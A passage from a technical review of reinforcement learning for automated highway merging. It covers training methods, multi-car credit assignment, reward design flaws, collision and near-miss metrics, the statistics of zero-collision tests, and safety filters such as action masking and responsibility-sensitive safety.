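where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy braked with a probability of 30%, the algorithm gains nothing by raising that probability above 36% in one round. It then collects new driving data and repeats the process. PPO handles continuous actions such as steering, but it cannot reuse old data as freely as DQN can.

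Neither method contains anything specific to cars. What the policy learns about driving comes from the observations, the simulator and the reward.

### Training several cars at once

If each car learns separately, it treats the other cars as part of its environment, even though they are also learning. A car may learn to cut in because the car behind always brakes, then crash a thousand episodes later because that car no longer brakes. Nakka and colleagues point out that this undermines an assumption the learning methods need to converge.

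A single neural network could instead drive every car, but with eight cars and five manoeuvres each, it would have to choose among 390,625 joint actions. Irshayyid adds that one car's effect on average traffic speed is delayed and hard to detect in a large road network.

A common compromise is to share information only during training. Nakka and colleagues' critic receives every car's observations and actions (56 numbers for eight cars), so it has the data to account for changes in other cars' behaviour. Each actor receives only its own six numbers, and the cars no longer need the critic once training ends. The researchers demonstrated the trained policies in three scenarios with at most eight cars, all of them CAVs. This kind of critic accepts only a fixed number of cars, so Irshayyid uses a self-attention network, which can process a varying number.

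### Dividing the credit

Suppose car B on the main road slows down, car A merges ahead of it from the ramp, and car C, half a kilometre back, plays no part. If the merge earns the team 6 points and each car gets an equal share, C receives 2 points for whatever it was doing. Training then reinforces an irrelevant action. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

*MARL-CC* (2025) proposes dividing the reward by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. For $n$ cars, car $i$ receives

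$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all cars and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ would achieve without the rest. The formula averages what car $i$ adds to every possible group of the others. If the merge needs both A and B, each receives 3 points and C receives none. The computation grows quickly with the number of cars, because three cars form 8 possible groups, counting the empty one, but 30 form more than a billion. The algorithm also has to estimate what each group would have achieved.

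Teng and colleagues estimate how much one car influences another. Their model predicts a car's next manoeuvre from what its neighbour just did, then compares this with the average prediction across all five manoeuvres the neighbour could have chosen. A large difference indicates influence. Because two cars may brake together for a jam that neither caused, the model includes an estimate of shared conditions based on recent history. If that estimate misses a common cause, the cause's effect will look like influence.

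They assign blame separately, based on how much an action raises the risk of a bad outcome compared with a safe reference policy. The correction for a dangerous cut-in can then go to the car that cut in, even if the car behind was the one at risk.

### Reward weights as parameters

To make IDM keep longer gaps, an engineer raises its time headway. A trained network has no such setting, so the engineer changes the reward and retrains the network. A reward can also require choosing more numbers than IDM does. IDM has six parameters, while Wu and colleagues' reward has more than fifteen coefficients for terms such as progress, lane position, steering and distance to other cars.

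Poudel, Li and Li (2024), in *CARL*, show how much the weights matter. They trained two policies with PPO, using the same observations and actions but different rewards. The test road was a single-lane ring with 22 vehicles, as in the Japanese experiment on stop-and-go waves. Leaving out some extra terms for particular stages of congestion, the rewards were

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = 0.75\,v - 2|a|, \qquad r_{\text{safety}} = 0.15\,\bar v - 4|a|$$

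where $v$ is the trained car's speed, $\bar v$ the average speed of all vehicles and $a$ the trained car's acceleration. In the efficiency reward, accelerating or braking at 1 metre per second squared cancels out 2.7 metres per second of speed. In the safety reward, it cancels out 27. Neither formula contains a distance or a collision, so the safety policy has to become safer by driving smoothly.

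The table compares the two policies with the best result from any of four hand-written controllers at each penetration rate. Time-to-collision is the time until two cars would collide at their current speeds, and the table gives the worst value among the automated cars. Above 5% penetration, the additional trained cars follow the first in a platoon and have a separate reward.

| Automated cars | Time-to-collision, safety policy | Best hand-written | Vehicles per hour, efficiency policy | Best hand-written |
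|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.95 s | 3.99 s | 1,242 | 1,343 |
| 20% | 5.84 s | 4.22 s | 1,336 | 1,392 |
| 40% | 4.22 s | 4.35 s | 1,430 | 1,426 |
| 60% | 6.58 s | 2.55 s | 1,473 | 1,448 |

With only simulated human drivers, who follow IDM, the worst time-to-collision was 1.82 seconds and the flow was 988 vehicles an hour. The efficiency policy raised flow by up to 49% over this baseline, but hand-written controllers achieved nearly all of that gain and did better at the two lower rates. The safety policy did much better than the hand-written controllers at three of the four rates. Its advantage over human drivers is harder to judge, because the comparison at 5% is between a single trained car and the worst of 22 human-driven ones.

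The safety policy also slowed traffic. With trained cars making up 5% of traffic, average speed was 3.11 metres per second under the safety policy and 4.02 under the efficiency policy when Poudel and colleagues disturbed the simulated human drivers with realistic braking and acceleration. At the density used for the table, the lower speed corresponds to about 950 vehicles an hour, slightly fewer than with no trained car. No single policy therefore achieved both of the study's main gains.

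### Rewards that favour the wrong outcome

A policy can maximise its reward and still drive badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and proposed eight checks for reward functions. One check compares the total reward for driving well but crashing halfway through a trip with the total for staying parked. They could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven of these gave the crash the higher total. For example, if a full trip earns 100 points and a crash deducts 40, crashing halfway leaves 10 points, while staying parked earns none.

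A second check finds the probability of success, $p$, at which the reward rates driving and staying parked equally:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If the crash penalty in the example rises to 150, crashing halfway scores −100 and $p$ is one half, so the reward would still favour driving for a car that crashed on 49% of its trips. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

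One of the nine was for a racing game, where normal road standards do not apply. A simulated merge also usually starts with the cars already moving, so a policy cannot stay parked. But if the reward undervalues crashes, a risky merge can still score higher than a slow one. Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy collision penalty can teach a policy not to move, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it during training.

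They also criticise rewards for a style of driving, which they found in 13 of the 19 publications. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Teng and colleagues' reward penalises a ramp car more as it nears the end of its lane, to encourage early merging. But early merges tend to be slow, which reduces the main road's capacity. The reward for speed may offset this, depending on the weights.

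Researchers usually set those weights by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. Tuning a reward with one algorithm also gives that algorithm an advantage in later comparisons. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that weights can be based on outside figures such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life, $11.6 million.

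Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded drivers, so it doesn't require a hand-written reward. Poudel and colleagues used it for some of their simulated human drivers because the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) accelerated and braked more gently than real drivers on a Tennessee motorway. Their network sets the acceleration when the gap is under 5 metres, and at longer gaps the acceleration is sampled randomly. Imitation can fail in situations missing from the recordings.

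### Combining learned and written control

Engineers can also limit learning to the decisions that are hardest to write as rules. *Optimizing on-ramp merging for connected and automated vehicles* (2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, divides the merge into two layers. A learned scheduler decides which car goes first and shows each car a virtual traffic signal, either "yield" or "green". An optimal controller then calculates a speed profile that avoids collisions. In simulation, main-road throughput rose by 12.5% compared with baseline methods, emergency braking fell by 28% and fuel use by 32%. These gains come from both layers together, so they do not show how much better the learned scheduler is than a simple rule such as first in, first out. The paper leaves multi-lane roads with mixed traffic to future work.

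*An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control* (Yi, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a learned policy to adjust the three parameters of a car-following equation as the car drives. The equation has the same form as the one used in cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC).

This structure lets the researchers test for string stability, meaning that disturbances shrink from car to car. With a positive gap constant, one part of the test is

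$$k_gT^2 + 2k_vT + 2k_a \ge 2$$

The full test also covers engine lag and late radio messages. FHWA's three constants pass at any headway if messages arrive instantly, but fail at the 1.1-second headway used by Yi and colleagues if messages arrive 0.2 seconds late. When the policy chooses constants that fail, a search looks for nearby values that pass. If it finds none, the original values stay in use.

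Yi and colleagues trained the policy on 900 recorded pairs of cars from a California freeway and tested it on 386 others. The danger score in the table measures how long and how far time-to-collision fell below 3 seconds. The last column compares the follower's acceleration with that of the car ahead, and a value below 1 means the disturbance shrank.

| Controller | Danger score | Jerkiness | Average headway | Disturbance passed on |
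|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 9.13 | 0.68 | 1.65 s | 1.04 |
| CACC with fixed constants | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.44 s | 1.01 |
| RL alone | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.39 s | 0.88 |
| RL choosing the constants | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.41 s | 0.71 |

The two RL versions in the table used the same learning algorithm and reward, so the equation probably accounts for much of the 30% reduction in danger between them. The comparison with CACC is weaker evidence, since a fixed controller tuned for the same goals might have done better.

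The researchers also varied the reward weights. Raising the safety weight from a third to 0.6 cut the danger score to 0.19 but increased jerkiness to 0.41. The same increase in the efficiency weight shortened the average headway by only 0.02 seconds. The efficiency reward peaks at a headway of 1.26 seconds, a value based on human driving data, so raising its weight does not favor headways below that value.

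The combined controller passed the stability test at every moment of the trials. This does not quite prove that it is stable, because the test assumes fixed constants and the policy keeps changing them. In a further simulation of 100 cars in a line, disturbances still shrank from each car to the next, although by only about 2% towards the back. All these tests involved following a car in a single lane, so they do not show whether the method would work when another car merges into the gap.

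## How collision risk, merge success and throughput are measured

An attempt to merge can end in success, collision, failure or abandonment. It succeeds if the car joins the main road at the intended place without hitting anything. It is a collision if the car hits another vehicle, and a failure if the car ends up in the wrong place or runs out of road. It is abandoned if the controller stops the attempt, for example because a safety check blocks the lane change. The merge success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on whether abandoned merges are counted as attempts.

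In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) show how much this can matter. Their simulated car moves from an ordinary lane to a place behind a platoon in the next lane, much like a merge. They trained policies with DQN, PPO and double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. A safety check blocked lane changes that would leave less than 2 seconds to a collision. The table shows outcomes in the heaviest traffic as percentages, and its last column recalculates success without the abandoned attempts.

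| Policy | Success | Failure or collision | Abandoned | Success without abandoned attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 99.9 |
| Double DQN | 95.5 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 99.8 |
| PPO | 96.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 99.6 |

PPO ranks first when all attempts are counted, but last when abandoned attempts are excluded. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, but readers who saw only that column would not know that DQN abandoned one attempt in twelve.

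A collision rate per episode means little unless the success rate is reported with it. A controller that never leaves the ramp has a collision rate of zero because it never enters main-road traffic, but its success rate is also zero.

### Collisions per episode, per merge and per kilometre

Researchers report collisions per simulated episode, per merge or per unit of distance driven. When a collision ends the episode, as in Yan, Cui and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), the rate per episode is the share of episodes that contain a crash. Longer episodes raise this rate, and if crashes are rare, doubling the length of every episode nearly doubles it, even though the driving has not changed. A rate per kilometre depends on how much ordinary road the simulation includes before and after the ramp.

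Suppose researchers test a bold and a cautious controller in 1,000 one-minute episodes each. Every episode has 20 cars, one of which must merge. Average speed is 20 metres per second with the bold controller and 12 with the cautious one, because the cautious car holds up traffic.

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Successful merges | 980 | 500 |
| Collisions | 12 | 8 |
| Abandoned attempts | 8 | 492 |
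| Distance driven by all cars | 24,000 km | 14,400 km |
| Collisions per 1,000 episodes | **12.0** | **8.0** |
| Collisions per 1,000 executed merges | **12.1** | **15.7** |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | **0.50** | **0.56** |

An executed merge here is one that ended in success or a collision. The cautious controller is safer per episode, but the bold one is safer per executed merge and per kilometre.

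The rate per executed merge is the most useful of these for a car that has to get onto the motorway. If the car tries again with the same odds after each abandoned attempt, its chance of crashing before it merges is 8 in 508 (1.6%) for the cautious controller and 12 in 992 (1.2%) for the bold one. The rate per episode would be more useful if the car could take another route instead.

### Time-to-collision and other indirect measures

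Collisions are rare even in simulation, so researchers also measure near-misses. Let $s$ be the gap from the front of a car to the rear of the car ahead, and let $v_F$ and $v_L$ be the speeds of the follower and the leader. Three common measures are

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad \text{DRAC} = \frac{(v_F - v_L)^2}{2s}, \qquad \text{PET} = t_{\text{enter}} - t_{\text{leave}}$$

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two cars would collide if both kept their present speed and course. *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment*, a report on automated vehicles, gives 1.5 seconds as the usual TTC threshold for a near-crash. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking rate that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap closes. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one car leaving a patch of road and another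 entering it.

A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds and a DRAC of 1.25 metres per second squared. A car 45 metres behind and closing at 15 metres per second has a TTC of 3 seconds and a DRAC of 2.5 metres per second squared. The slower approach is more dangerous by TTC but less dangerous by DRAC, because DRAC equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC.

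The formulas also differ between papers. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) prints DRAC without the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every value. Some simulations measure distance from front bumper to front bumper, which adds a car length to the gap. With 5-metre cars closing at 5 metres per second, that adds one second to TTC.

PET requires no prediction, but Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that its value is known only after the event, so a car cannot use it to avoid that event. When one car follows another, PET is the time gap between them, so a one-second threshold would count a platoon with 0.6-second gaps as being in conflict at every point on the road, however smoothly it drove.

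TTC has the opposite weakness. If the follower is no faster than the leader, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, even at a gap of 2 metres. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, examined 745,540 moments of car-following in drone recordings of merging traffic on a Chinese expressway, and in 51.2% of them the follower was no faster than the leader. Laughter then calculated what would happen if the leader suddenly braked at 6 metres per second squared and the follower braked equally hard one second later. Of the moments classed as safe under a 1.5-second TTC threshold, 14.3% would have ended in a collision. Leaders seldom brake that hard, so this figure measures exposure and does not forecast crashes. It matters for CAVs because a controller that keeps a very short headway can stay within the TTC threshold in ordinary driving but could still collide if the car ahead makes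 an emergency stop.

The simple TTC formula also assumes that both cars are in the same lane. A ramp car alongside a main-road car has no leader in its lane, so the formula gives no warning as the two converge. Two-dimensional versions predict the area each car will occupy and find when the areas first overlap. Salah and colleagues cite work in which the one-lane values differed from the two-dimensional values by roughly 20%, even at TTCs below 1.5 seconds.

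A study must then turn thousands of time-to-collision (TTC) readings into one figure. If one controller has a single encounter at 0.9 seconds and another has fifty at 1.4, the second looks safer by lowest TTC, but the first looks safer by the number of readings under 1.5 seconds.

### How well near-misses predict crashes

In an FHWA test, researchers simulated 83 urban intersections in British Columbia, counted conflicts from the simulated paths and compared the counts with insurance claims. According to FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2009 summary, conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes from one intersection to another, while a formula that used only average daily traffic explained 68%. The simulations covered only the morning peak, which put the conflict counts at a disadvantage. But busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes, so traffic volume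 probably accounts for some of the 41%. A comparison of two controllers holds traffic volume fixed, so this correlation is little help in judging whether the one with fewer conflicts would crash less.

FHWA also compared 11 pairs of road designs. Often one design had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones, so the ranking depended on whether the analyst considered frequency or severity worse. The simulations produced about 20,000 conflicts for every real crash, and the count depended heavily on the software. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) lists 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts from four simulators for the same intersection and morning peak. Two of the developers revised their software after the study, but conflict counts from different simulators still cannot be compared.

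Testing risk measures on recordings of real drivers avoids the simulator problem. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several measures could separate dangerous from safe driving. On 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, 99% of the warnings from two-dimensional time-to-collision (TTC) were correct when it was set to catch 80% of the dangerous sequences. This fell to 65% when it was set to catch 90%. Warning on every sequence would have been correct 58% of the time.

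On crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study, TTC scored zero at both levels, apparently because no threshold caught 80% of the crashes. Two related measures did better, with 87% and 93% of their warnings correct at the 80% level. The paper promotes a learned alternative to all of these measures, but TTC's failure on a second set of recordings is still a reason not to rely on it alone.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Simulating the Unseen* that such measures reliably rank the severity of events but do not reliably estimate absolute risk, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. One way to estimate absolute risk is extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the most severe near-misses and extends it to the point of collision, but the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the curve beyond the data.

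If the reward for a learned policy penalises a TTC below 2 seconds, the policy will learn to keep TTC above 2 seconds, including in ways that leave other dangers in place. A low count of TTC violations then shows that training worked, but not necessarily that the policy is safe. A fair safety comparison therefore needs a measure that neither controller was tuned on.

### Throughput, travel time and delay

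Throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point, or reach their exit, per unit of time. It is useful for comparing two controllers only when traffic is close to the road's capacity. If 1,500 cars an hour arrive at a road that can carry 2,000, throughput will be 1,500 cars an hour with almost any controller.

When more cars arrive than a merge can handle, measured throughput depends on where the cars are counted. Suppose 1,700 main-road cars and 500 ramp cars arrive each hour, and 2,000 can pass the merge. One controller holds ramp cars back and lets through 1,700 from the main road and 300 from the ramp. Another lets through 1,500 from the main road and all 500 from the ramp. Both controllers have the same throughput after the merge, but the first has 13% more on the main road before it.

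Travel time is the time from a car's entry to its exit, and delay is the part of it that traffic causes:

$$\text{delay} = (t_{\text{exit}} - t_{\text{entry}}) - \frac{L}{v_0}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the route and $v_0$ is the speed on an empty road. A car that takes 55 seconds to cover a kilometre with $v_0 = 25$ metres per second has a delay of 15 seconds. The average should include every car, because a merge that saves the ramp car 5 seconds but delays twenty main-road cars by one second each adds 15 seconds to the total delay. It should also include cars still queuing when the simulation stops and cars that could not enter because the road was full, since leaving them out would exclude the worst jams from the average.

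Merging time is prone to the same error when researchers average it over successful episodes only. Suppose two controllers each face 80 easy merges and 20 hard ones, with a limit of 60 seconds. Controller A completes the easy merges in 10 seconds and the hard ones in 30, for an average of 14. Controller B completes the easy ones in 10 seconds and none of the hard ones. Its average over successes is 10 seconds, so it looks faster than A only because the average leaves out its failures. Counting each failure as 60 seconds raises B's average to 20, which still understates the delay because those cars have not merged when the time limit is reached. Collisions need a separate count, since a car that crashes after 3 seconds could otherwise be recorded as taking 3 seconds, which would lower the average.

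Something similar may affect Yin and colleagues' finding that PPO needed about 10% more decision steps per event than the other two policies, because a quick move into the wrong place counts as a short event. PPO's extra steps were most noticeable when the platoon lane was much busier than the other lane, and in those conditions the other two policies' success rates fell below 90%.

### Zero collisions and the rule of three

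A test without collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. If a controller collides in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

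After 300 episodes without a collision, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 1%. A controller that collides in 1% of episodes would still complete all 300 without a collision about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300}$ is 4.9%), so the test cannot establish a lower rate. With the two-sided 95% interval that many papers report, the upper bound after $n$ collision-free episodes is 3.7/$n$, or 1.2% for 300 episodes. Lowering the one-sided bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 collision-free episodes, and a single collision among them raises it to nearly 0.16%.

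In *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging*, Liu, Jahedinia and colleagues (2024) built their test from 200 pairs of cars on German motorways whose paths carried a risk of collision. They report that their merging strategies assured safety in every case with CAVs. With no collisions in 200 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 1.5%. Because the researchers chose dangerous merges, the bound applies only to such merges. The rate over all merges could be far lower, but the test does not measure it.

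The rule fails if the episodes are not independent. Ten merges in the same simulated traffic jam provide less information than ten separate trials. The rule also fails if researchers use the test to choose the controller. Suppose they save 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true collision rate of 1%, and run each through 300 new episodes. There is a 63% chance that at least one version will have no collisions, so the version they choose needs to be tested again on different episodes.

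Comparing two controllers takes even more episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 1% and 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 4,700 episodes for each controller. The 12 and 8 collisions in the earlier example could easily have come from equally safe controllers.

### Plotting safety against efficiency

Most controllers have a setting that trades safety against speed, such as the headway in IDM or the reward weights of a learned policy, so comparing controllers at one setting each may show only that their engineers chose different compromises. It is fairer to run each controller at many settings in the same traffic and plot collisions per 1,000 merges against average delay, with one point per setting. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A controller's frontier consists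 of its points that none of its other points dominate. If the learned policy's frontier is closer to zero on both axes along its whole length, the policy is better whatever the user's priorities. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much delay the user will accept.

Many studies instead combine the measures into one weighted score. In the invented example below, the score is the delay in seconds plus a weight times the number of collisions, and lower is better.

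| Controller | Collisions per 1,000 merges | Average delay | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 s | 22 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 17 s | 22 | 27 |
| C | 10 | 8 s | 18 | 28 |

With a weight of 1, C ranks first, and A and B tie even though B has two and a half times as many collisions. With a weight of 2, A ranks first and C last. B never ranks first, because it beats A only at weights below 1 and C only at weights above 1.8. But neither A nor C dominates B, and B is the only choice for a road authority that will accept at most 5 collisions and 18 seconds of delay.

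The weights themselves can be hard to interpret because each term in the reward has its own scale. In the reward for a learned lane-change system, *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives safety a weight of 0.5, lane changing 0.4, deadlock on the ramp 0.1, and efficiency and comfort 0.05 each. Safety's weight is ten times comfort's, yet under the paper's formulas, following 10% closer than the calculated safe distance lowers the reward by 0.05, the same as braking at 3.4 metres per second squared. If restoring the safe distance would require harder braking than that, the policy scores better, for that moment, by staying too close.

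## Collision penalties and safety filters for learned policies

A policy will learn to drive too close if its reward is higher for doing so. Engineers can make the policy more careful by raising the penalties for danger during training. They can also add a safety filter, a separate module that checks each action before the car carries it out and blocks or corrects the unsafe ones. Penalties only make dangerous actions rarer, while a filter can in principle rule them out, as long as it correctly predicts what happens next.

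### Penalties and a filter on the same task

Yin and colleagues tried both methods on their platoon-joining task in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. The inner lane of their two-lane highway is reserved for platoons, with a speed limit of 120 kilometres per hour. The outer lane has a limit of 100, and half of its vehicles are CAVs. One of these CAVs has to move in directly behind a chosen platoon. It usually starts ahead of that platoon, so it must slow down, let the platoon pass, change lanes and catch up.

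The policy observes 15 numbers, mostly the speeds and distances of nearby vehicles. Every half second it either changes lanes or picks one of five accelerations between −2 and 2 metres per second squared. Once the car is in the inner lane, ordinary cooperative cruise control closes the gap to 5 metres. The reward has these parts:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Joins behind the chosen platoon | +100 |
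| Joins there with a time-to-collision under 2 s, ahead or behind | a further −100 |
| Joins there less than 10 m behind the platoon | −2 per metre too close |
| Joins there more than 20 m behind it | −0.5 per metre too far |
| Stays in lane with a time-to-collision under 1 s | −50 |
| Stays in lane with jerk above 4 m/s³ | minus the jerk |
| Joins in the wrong place, or runs out of road | −50 |
| Collides | −10,000 |

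Yin and colleagues trained PPO, DQN and double DQN for a million decisions each. PPO succeeded in about 98% of attempts and collided in under 1% at every traffic level they tested. DQN and double DQN fell below 90% success when the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour, because they often joined in the wrong place or never joined. Without the time-to-collision penalties, these failures were much rarer, but most collision rates rose. Based on the table, the reason may be that a join with a time-to-collision under 2 seconds earns 100 points and loses 100, so the policy often gains nothing by joining a crowded lane.

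The researchers then removed the time-to-collision penalties from the reward and relied instead on the safety check described earlier, which uses the same thresholds. With 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane, collisions fell to 0.1% or less for all three algorithms, but the cars abandoned between 2.8% and 8.3% of joins. Some of these joins would have succeeded, though with little time to spare.

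The better method depended on the algorithm. With the check, DQN succeeded in 92% to 94% of attempts and double DQN in 96% to 97%, both higher than with the penalties. PPO succeeded in 94% to 97%, slightly less often than with the penalties, but had fewer collisions. Yin and colleagues did not report a test that combined the two methods.

Abandoning a join has little consequence in this task because the car can carry on in the outer lane, but a car on a ramp has only the rest of its acceleration lane. Like time-to-collision, the check also ignores how small the gap is when the car behind is no faster, so it lets a car pull in 2 metres ahead of another.

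### What price a reward puts on a crash

The reward implies how much risk a policy should accept. Suppose the car has one chance to join, which ends in a collision with probability $p$ and otherwise succeeds without other penalties. Not trying counts as a failure and costs 50 points. The reward favours trying if

$$100(1-p) - 10{,}000\,p > -50 \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{150}{10{,}100} \approx 1.5\%$$

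With a collision penalty of 10,000 and a success bonus of 100, the reward still favours a manoeuvre that ends in a crash one time in 67. Someone who merged twice a day at that rate would crash about every five weeks. The time-to-collision penalty makes the reward stricter. If it cancels the success bonus, attempting the manoeuvre is worthwhile only when the crash probability $p$ is below 0.5%.

A real car can usually wait, so the acceptable collision risk also depends on the discount factor. Yin and colleagues set it to 0.9 per decision, which makes a success five seconds from now worth 35 points today. Joining immediately is worth $100 - 10{,}100p$, where $p$ is the probability of a collision. The car should therefore accept a collision risk of up to 0.64% to avoid waiting five seconds for a perfectly safe gap. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same rewards, the acceptable risk would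 fall to 0.09%.

Lowering the break-even probability in the one-chance case to one in a million would require a collision penalty of about 150 million points. Even that penalty would have no effect unless collisions occurred during training. A million training decisions, at 10 to 15 per attempt, amount to fewer than 100,000 attempts. A policy that crashed once in a million attempts would most likely complete all of them without a crash, and the algorithm could not distinguish it from one that never crashes.

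The 10,000-point penalty is the same for a light touch and a crash at full speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes rewards that set the penalty according to what the car hits, and suggests including its speed at impact. According to the review, no existing standard defines safety in a form that engineers can put into a reward. The two standards it considers are ISO 26262, which covers failures in a vehicle's electronics, and SOTIF, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed.

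Ranking the goals avoids having to price a crash in points. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule a measure of risk, an acceptable threshold and a place in an order of priority. If $q_i$ is a controller's risk under rule $i$ and $\gamma_i$ the threshold, only the excess counts:

$$e_i = \max(q_i - \gamma_i,\ 0)$$

Suppose the first rule allows one collision per 10,000 merges and the second concerns headway. Two controllers that average 0.5 and 0.9 collisions per 10,000 merges tie on the first rule, so their ranking depends on headway. A controller that averages three collisions ranks below both, however fast it is. A weighted reward cannot treat risk this way, because a large enough gain in speed can always offset a small increase in collision risk.

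Wongpiromsarn tried the method on a simulated highway merge, with rules for collisions, hard braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. The risk measure averaged only the worst outcomes, so many uneventful merges could not offset a few terrible ones. The search algorithm divides the possible controller settings into boxes and discards those that cannot contain the best settings. With ten divisions per setting, four settings give 10,000 boxes and eight give 100 million. The search therefore suits a controller with a handful of parameters better than a neural network with thousands, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

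### Three ways to correct an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts safety filters by how they change a policy's action. A filter has to change the action when, for example, the policy selects an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared but only values between −6 and 0.5 have been verified as safe.

- Action masking limits the policy's choice to the range from −6 to 0.5 in the first place.
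- Action replacement discards the 2 and substitutes a verified action, often a fixed emergency response such as braking at 6.
- Action projection moves the 2 to the nearest verified value, 0.5.

Yin and colleagues' check is closest to replacement, since the car gives up an unsafe lane change. Engineers often call such a filter a shield. In an early version that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the policy ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Engineers had to list every possible state of the system and work out the safe actions beforehand. That effort grows exponentially with the number of states, which rules the method out for dense traffic.

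Yan and colleagues use masking for highway driving and ramp merging. Their car checks whether it has a safe distance to the vehicles ahead and behind, in its own lane and in the next. A table lists the permitted actions for each of the 16 combinations of safe and unsafe distances. If the car ahead is too close and the other three distances are safe, the policy may slow down or change lanes. If the only unsafe distance is to the car behind in its own lane, the policy may take any action except slowing down.

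When both distances in the vehicle's own lane are unsafe and the next lane is not clear, the table permits only holding speed, a default that has not been shown to be safe. A mask can therefore leave no safe action if the situation has deteriorated too far.

Krasowski and colleagues avoid this by counting an action as safe only if it leads to a state that also has a safe action, and so on until the end of the episode. Checking this requires a model that covers everything the car and its surroundings might really do. With such a model, the filter may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one. A penalty in the reward needs no such model, which is its main practical advantage.

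In experiments on balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone, all three kinds of filter kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Training also went better when the reward included a small penalty each time the filter intervened. The ranking of the filters may not carry over to traffic, where other road users also act.

### Safe distance as a written rule

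No model covers everything a human driver might do. Engineers often settle for a weaker goal, in which an unavoidable collision that another driver causes does not count against the car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) turned this idea into a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The central rule is a minimum distance to the car ahead, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) writes as

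$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, and the rear car accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$, the least braking reasonably expected of it.

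The minimum distance depends heavily on these assumptions. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one, it is 78 metres. It falls to 3.3 metres if the rear car responds within a tenth of a second and both cars brake at exactly 6. RSS is therefore a hand-calibrated limit, and how cautious a filter built on it makes a learned policy depends on the values engineers choose.

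A merging car needs this distance both ahead and behind. With the cautious values and all cars at the same speed, the whole gap must be about 6.5 seconds long. In a main-road lane carrying 1,000 randomly spaced cars an hour, roughly one gap in six is at least that long.

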